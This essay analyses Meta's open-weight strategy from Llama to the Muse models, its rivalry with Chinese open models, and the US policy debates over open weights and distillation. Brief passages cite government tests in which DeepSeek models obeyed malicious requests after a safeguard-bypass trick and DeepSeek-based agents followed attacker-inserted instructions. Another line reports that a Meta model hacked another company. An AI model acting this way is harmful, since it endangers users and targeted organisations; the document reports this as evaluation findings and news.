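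LeCun, who had first proposed giving Llama away, kept arguing for openness. Quartz reported that he was sharing praise for the "open release of Llama that changed the field" while Zuckerberg reconsidered the policy. In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company that would develop world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long doubted that language models alone could reach human-level intelligence, so he wasn't leaving simply because Meta might close its models.

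Wang's team released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, after nine months of work. The team rebuilt the model from scratch and gave it a "Contemplating" mode, in which several sub-agents work on a problem in parallel (The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026)). Meta kept the weights private. It told Axios that the model was a major improvement on Llama 4 and significantly narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026)). In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark beat every other model on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, scoring 42.8 percent to 40.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, it scored 74.8 percent, about a point more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

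The new team had therefore fixed much of the technical failure in a year. But people outside Meta could no longer download its best model, so that model could not become the American open standard Zuckerberg had wanted.

### Developers turn to Chinese models

By then many developers had moved from Llama to Chinese models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 brief by Stanford University researchers, reported that Alibaba's Qwen had passed Llama in September to become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all downloads from the site and American developers for 15.9 percent. The change was larger among the modified versions of models that other people make and publish. In September 2025, 63 percent of new modified versions were based on Chinese models.

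Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of people. The number of derivative models is better evidence that a model has become a standard in Zuckerberg's sense, because anyone who retrains a model has chosen to build on it.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, presented a timeline of the most important open-weight releases in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*). Meta has four entries, from the first Llama in February 2023 to Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Lambert left out Llama 4. The only American model he lists after R1 is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025. The selection is his own, but he wants American open models to succeed.

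In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert writes that Western open models attract "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. He doesn't think developers prefer Chinese models as such. If he is right, Llama lost its position because it fell behind, and a good enough American model could recover much of it.

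### Open weights again

In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay renewing his case for American open models. On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for use in agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Wang said the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, would follow.

Before they did, Meta announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. It had trained both at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. Lambert judged that on traditional benchmarks they were behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and level with leading models from OpenAI and Google. Customers can use Wonder through Meta's API or its coding tool, but Wonder Full only through a subscription to the coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Wang said Meta was keeping Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons (Kitson,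 *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms in its title that this was the model Wang had promised. Meta gave it extra safety training before release, since a company cannot put its own filters around a model that other people run. Some observers thought the training had damaged the model, because it was weaker than Muse Spark 1.3, which was already out. Lambert compared it with version 1.2 instead and found that it scored only one point lower on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

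Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 5.1 percent of them, or 42 billion, for each token, a proportion very close to V3's. It accepts up to a million tokens of text, and Meta says it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)). At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 816 gigabytes of that memory, so few people will run it at home.

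Its licence is stricter than those of several Chinese competitors. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of prohibited uses, and companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so Lambert is unsure whether a developer can safely train another model on them. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them, though Moonshot, another Chinese company, sets a similar revenue limit for Kimi K3. Lambert expects many people to ignore Meta's terms, but he thinks they are a needless risk for a company trying to win developers back.

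### How Meta compares with its Chinese rivals

Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Lambert agreed, and said it led "by quite some margin". He placed it above the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and close to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but behind two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July. He counted more than twenty Chinese open models that were better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection. He estimated that these two releases had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half.

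Meta lost even the American lead within seven weeks. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, compared open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time (Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score:

| Leader on 3 December 2026 | Score | Days since a closed model reached that score |
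|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open model) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon's Ergo (best American open model) | 323 | 177 |

By this measure, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. The figure depends on how quickly closed models improved between the two scores, and a single index can't show which model is better for a particular job. But Raschka's results agree well enough with Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete and put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones.

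According to Raschka's older figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed leaders when it came out, while R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. By this measure, DeepSeek had not brought open models closer to the frontier than Meta had six months earlier. Meta then failed to produce a strong successor, and Chinese companies kept releasing better models.

Meta could probably narrow the current gap with China's open models by releasing the weights of Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranks among the best models from any company. It has chosen to keep that model for its own products and paying customers, so its strongest open model is weaker than the best Chinese ones.

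## The argument that American open models must lead

By August 2026 Chinese companies led in open models, and Zuckerberg was still arguing that American ones had to. Meta made the argument in pieces: in a submission to the White House in March 2025, in Zuckerberg's interviews that spring, and in his essay of August 2026. Put together, it runs like this:

1. One family of open models will become the standard on which the world builds.
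2. Its maker will gain developers, hardware designed around its models, and influence over the values in other people's products.
3. The United States should therefore do nothing to slow its own open models.

The third step also requires assuming that a gain for an American company is a gain for the country and that developers would settle on Chinese models if American ones came later.

Meta made the argument most bluntly in its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, which was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan. Meta warned that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds" and embed authoritarian values in the process. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, which quotes the submission, points out that Meta had lobbied for the same policy before DeepSeek was widely known.

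### Does the world settle on one open model?

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg what would hold anyone to a standard, since a developer who has built software around DeepSeek's model can easily switch it to Llama 4, and Meta itself had just changed Llama's architecture between versions. Zuckerberg asked what Patel meant, then talked about the values inside models instead.

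Zuckerberg's comments in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from about the same time, support Patel. Meta was launching a paid service for running Llama, and Zuckerberg explained that developers could switch from OpenAI's service by replacing one web address with another. He saw this as an attraction, but it also means the market has very little lock-in. He added that companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama as an open standard had started building their own models instead.

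Popular open models do create some lock-in. Anyone who has retrained a model must redo that work to switch to another, and chip makers tune their software to popular designs. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open release attract users, wide use speeds up improvement, and the better models attract more users. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives. But Llama once had this advantage too, and Qwen overtook it in downloads five months after Llama 4 came out.

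In July 2026 Meta signed Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which recommends open weights partly because customers do not want to be "locked into a single provider". If open weights do prevent lock-in, developers around the world are unlikely to stay with any one family of open models for long.

In his 10 August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg no longer predicts a single standard. He wants the United States and its allies to lead the open "ecosystem". He writes that companies copy one another's innovations within months and that people always want the most advanced model, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". This argument is much easier to believe than the first premise. It also lowers the stakes, because a country that falls behind can win users back with a better model.

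### The values inside a model

Zuckerberg told Patel that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world", and that it would take more than light fine-tuning to change the values in Chinese ones. His example was an American model, Meta's own Llama. When Meta tried an early version in another language, which he thought was French, users said it sounded like an American who had learned the language.

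Zuckerberg had given Joe Rogan a starker example in January 2025, saying that DeepSeek's model would not answer questions about Xi Jinping and would deny that the Tiananmen Square killings had happened. The investor Kevin Xu tested this for his blog, Interconnected, by asking DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models whether anything politically significant had happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi was a good president. Both models answered both questions when he ran them on his laptop, but DeepSeek's model refused both on the company's own website. Xu concluded that the censorship was mostly in the Chinese companies' online services, and that Zuckerberg was "not really" right about the models themselves.

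His evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The DeepSeek model on his laptop was V2, which is older than the one Zuckerberg was discussing. When Xu ran DeepSeek on Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France, it refused the 1989 question and answered the one about Xi in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency. No Chinese company was filtering those answers, so the censorship was probably in the weights. Xu said he had spent less than an hour on the test and that somebody should do it properly.

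China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, tested R1 on DeepSeek's app and on a neutral company's servers, and tested a smaller version on its own computers. It found traces of official "guidance" in all three. It also argued that testers should look beyond refusals, because Chinese propaganda works as much by emphasising approved facts as by silence.

Outsiders can remove at least some of this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained R1, which it named R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts that touched on them, according to The Decoder. It then had human annotators and other language models judge the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples (Perplexity's *R1 1776*). The work took weeks, which seems to conflict with Zuckerberg's remark about fine-tuning. But Perplexity ran the evaluation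 of its own model, and retraining on known subjects may leave a slant on subjects nobody thought to list. Most people who download a model will not retrain it to remove political slant.

The best measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The test used 190 questions (Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*). DeepSeek's V3.1 followed the party's line in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,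 Warn Researchers*).

Later that year CAISI found the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The censorship is real but concentrated in Chinese, the language of the people Beijing most wants to reach, so the Chinese results are a poor guide to what a developer in Brazil or Egypt would get.

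Zuckerberg also worried that a foreign model could plant vulnerabilities in the code it writes, for that country's spies to use later. CAISI found serious security problems in DeepSeek's models, but they are signs of weak safety training rather than sabotage. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had inserted into the material they were working on.

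CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary responded to the DeepSeek report by announcing that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for some caution about the agency's findings, though it has since published results less favorable to American models. In 2025 it found an American model 35 percent cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, though it estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It gave no censorship results for V4.

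Buyers do not seem to care much whether a model is censored, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues. This helps Meta's argument in one respect, because customers will not correct the problem by themselves. But it also means that American values will not sell an American model that is worse or more expensive than a Chinese one.

The values claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of Zuckerberg's essay. He wants the leading AI systems to "encode our values", meaning those of the United States and its allies. A few pages later he criticises other laboratories for imposing a central set of values and says that an agent should share its user's goals rather than its maker's. The French testers might have asked why the remedy was an American standard. LeCun has long favoured having many countries train an open base model together instead, with each contributing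 material in its own languages. That would address the French complaint, but it would need funding, and Meta had already failed to find partners to share the cost of Llama.

### What Meta asked for in 2026

Most of the essay is about giving everyone a personal AI agent, but it also makes detailed requests to the US government. Zuckerberg wants it to loosen restrictions on training data, which he says burden American laboratories more than foreign ones. (In March 2025 Meta had asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use.) He wants the law to protect distillation. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models, arguing that they would leave Americans with worse AI. He supports export controls on chips, and he wants data centres and power plants to be built faster.

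Above all, he does not want the government to delay releases. He believes any policy that slows them "even by a month" could "add significant risk to American leadership".

Zuckerberg's opposition to a ban on Chinese models deserves some credit, because a ban would have removed Muse Spark Open's strongest competitors from the American market. His support for chip controls is more convenient, because the controls hurt only his rivals. He told Patel that they were "clearly working", since DeepSeek's engineers had spent their time getting more out of restricted chips and had produced a model that handled only text. But Meta had reportedly set up war rooms to study those same efficiency gains.

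The claim about a month is hard to defend as a general rule, and Zuckerberg partly withdraws it by allowing that when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, taking longer over new risks may be safer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow "in coming weeks". Meta took more than two months to release them, and nobody has suggested that this wait put American leadership at risk.

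The essay proposes two safeguards in place of a mandatory review. First, Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg presents this as a check on himself, but he also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors depend on his votes for their seats. Second, laboratories would give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and provide engineers to help it find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. This would give officials useful warning but no power to stop a release, and a partly trained model may behave differently from the finished one.

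### How the administration responded

The administration gave Meta much of what it had asked for in 2025. In July, the AI Action Plan encouraged open models and said they could become global standards in some fields. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the DeepSeek report. In September, the government arranged access to Llama for every federal department and agency, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Offers Llama to Feds to Speed Government AI Adoption*.

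The US government was less predictable in 2026. In June it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's closed models, the first such measure against particular models instead of chips. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality. A developer of open-weight models could not have switched them off, because other people would already have had copies on their own machines.

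In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Parts of the administration were soon considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to PPC Land. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and dozens of other companies responded by signing the letter that Microsoft published, which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) noted.

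### The quarrel over distillation

Zuckerberg told Patel that distillation could capture 90 or 95 percent of a large model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size, and let developers combine the strengths of several models. In the August essay he stated the general principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and wrote that the United States could not lead in open models if it gave it up.

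Anthropic wants the government to crack down on what it calls industrial-scale distillation, in which a company collects answers from a rival's model in bulk and trains its own model on them. According to the summary in Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, Anthropic's report names three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and describes more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 fake accounts. A House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) report had already alleged that DeepSeek built its model with stolen American technology.

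Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a company statement of 27 July that distilling a model takes far less computation than training one from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories partly escape the chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier. If Amodei is right, two of Zuckerberg's requests conflict, because the freedom to distil weakens the chip controls he wants to keep.

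The best answer for Meta is that a strict American rule would bind American companies, while a laboratory already running thousands of fake accounts would ignore it. Critics also question Anthropic's standing to complain. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observed that AI companies have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The July letter, which Meta signed, distinguishes ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and accepts targeted legal measures against those efforts. Amodei endorsed that passage. Zuckerberg's principle is broader than the letter's and, taken literally, would also excuse the fake accounts. Meta also does not fully apply the principle to itself, since Muse Spark Open's licence puts conditions on the model's outputs.

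### Help for China, and Meta's record there

The oldest objection is that American open models also strengthen Chinese developers, as the army researchers who adapted Llama had shown. Meta had a better reply in 2026 than in 2024, because Chinese companies now publish stronger open models than Muse Spark Open and can learn little from it that they could not learn from Chinese models. But this reply works only while American open models are behind. If they took a clear lead, as Meta wants, every release would again give Chinese laboratories something they lacked.

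Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Meta had begun briefing Chinese officials on AI in 2015, when it was trying to enter the Chinese market. She also said that Llama had contributed to DeepSeek's progress. Meta called her testimony false and said that it does not operate its services in China today.

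Her account of the briefings, if accurate, would make Meta's patriotism look recent and convenient, but it would not show that Meta's argument is wrong. The technical record only modestly supports her claim about Llama's contribution, since DeepSeek drew less on Llama by the time of V3.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Amodei objects to the whole emphasis on open models. He says that Anthropic has never advocated banning them, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worries most about an authoritarian government having more powerful AI than the United States. Whether a model is open is "irrelevant" to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. On this view, Meta is competing over which models people download, when what matters is which country can build the strongest one.

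His second worry is misuse. Openness does matter here, because nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released. The July letter concedes this, but its signatories argue that defenders need strong models too, and that outside researchers will find and fix more weaknesses in an open model. Zuckerberg adds that companies dealing with recent security incidents, including Hugging Face, relied on open models to patch their systems.

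That argument is a good one in cybersecurity, where a defender can install a fix in hours. Amodei doubts that it applies to biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and that laboratories should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". This last point does not work for open weights, because by the time the examples emerge, the model that caused them is already on thousands of computers.

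Amodei's remedy is mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He admits that testing would have to be global and that China would have to agree. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons because China would benefit too. Meta can fairly answer that until China agrees, American rules would bind only American models. Testing need not take long, though. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of the model's hacking ability done between those dates.

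When people talk of a race, they tend to neglect such checks. Platformer reported that the word "safety" does not appear in Meta's 2025 submission. The 2026 essay discusses safety at length, but it came out days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the essay by calling for a pause in development (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

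### What Meta stands to gain

Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, told the Associated Press that only Meta gains if everyone uses its systems. PPC Land noted that the essay never mentions advertising, which brought the company $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Zuckerberg was more candid with Stratechery, saying that Meta builds models because it needs them for its own services and decides afterwards whether to publish them.

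A company can profit from a policy that is also good for the country, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has interests of its own. It is more useful to ask whether open models need Meta to survive. Zuckerberg told Patel that they might. He suspected that other companies had begun publishing weights only because Meta did, and that they might stop if Meta stopped, much as Google had made Android less open over time.

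Meta then ran the experiment. It published no major open language model between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, and other companies kept releasing theirs.
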